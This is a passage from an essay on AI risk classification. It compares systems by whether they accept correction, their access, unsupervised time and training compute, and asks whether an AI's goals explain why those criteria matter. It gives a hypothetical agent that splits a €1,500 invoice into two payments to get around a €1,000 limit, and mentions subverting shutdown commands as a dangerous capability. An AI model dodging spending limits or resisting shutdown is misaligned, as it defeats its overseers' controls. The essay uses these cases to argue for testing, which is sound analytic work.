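| Accepts correction? | Yes | Yes, it has no way to resist | Usually | Needs testing |
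| Ability | One narrow task | Superhuman at one game | Broad, perhaps including dangerous knowledge | Broad, including programming |
| Access | A screen | A board | The people who read its answers | Files and commands, perhaps the internet |
| Time unsupervised | Long, but each route is separate | One game | One answer | Hours or days |
| Training computation | None | Far below legal thresholds | Possibly above them | The same as the language model |

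Training computation can't distinguish the last two systems, because they have the same weights. Tests of dangerous knowledge would also give similar results for both, which is reasonable if the concern is biological weapons. If the concern is losing control of a system, we have to look at its access, time and goals, which change when somebody adds the scaffold.

### Do the other criteria depend on goals?

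Defenders of the original distinction can reply that goals explain why these other criteria matter. Suppose a company lets two systems pay invoices of up to €1,000 each. One is a fixed program, and the other is an agent with instructions to keep suppliers happy. When an invoice for €1,500 arrives, the program rejects it, but the agent splits it into two payments of €750. Both systems had the same permission, but the agent got around the limit because it was trying to get the supplier paid.

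The same reasoning explains why extra time matters little for a thermostat but a great deal for an agent that can use it to look for a way around a restriction. It also helps evaluators decide which abilities to test. The Sanders bill's summary lists subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability, and the argument about instrumental subgoals gives a reason to test for it before any system has caused a disaster that way.

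This reply is strong for loss of control but weaker for other dangers. A driverless car with faulty brakes is dangerous because it is heavy and fast, whatever it is trying to do. With biological weapons, the goal that matters is the user's. Even in the invoice example, where thinking about goals leads the company to test the agent with an invoice above the limit, the company can run the same test on any system it plans to trust with money, without deciding whether that system really has a goal.
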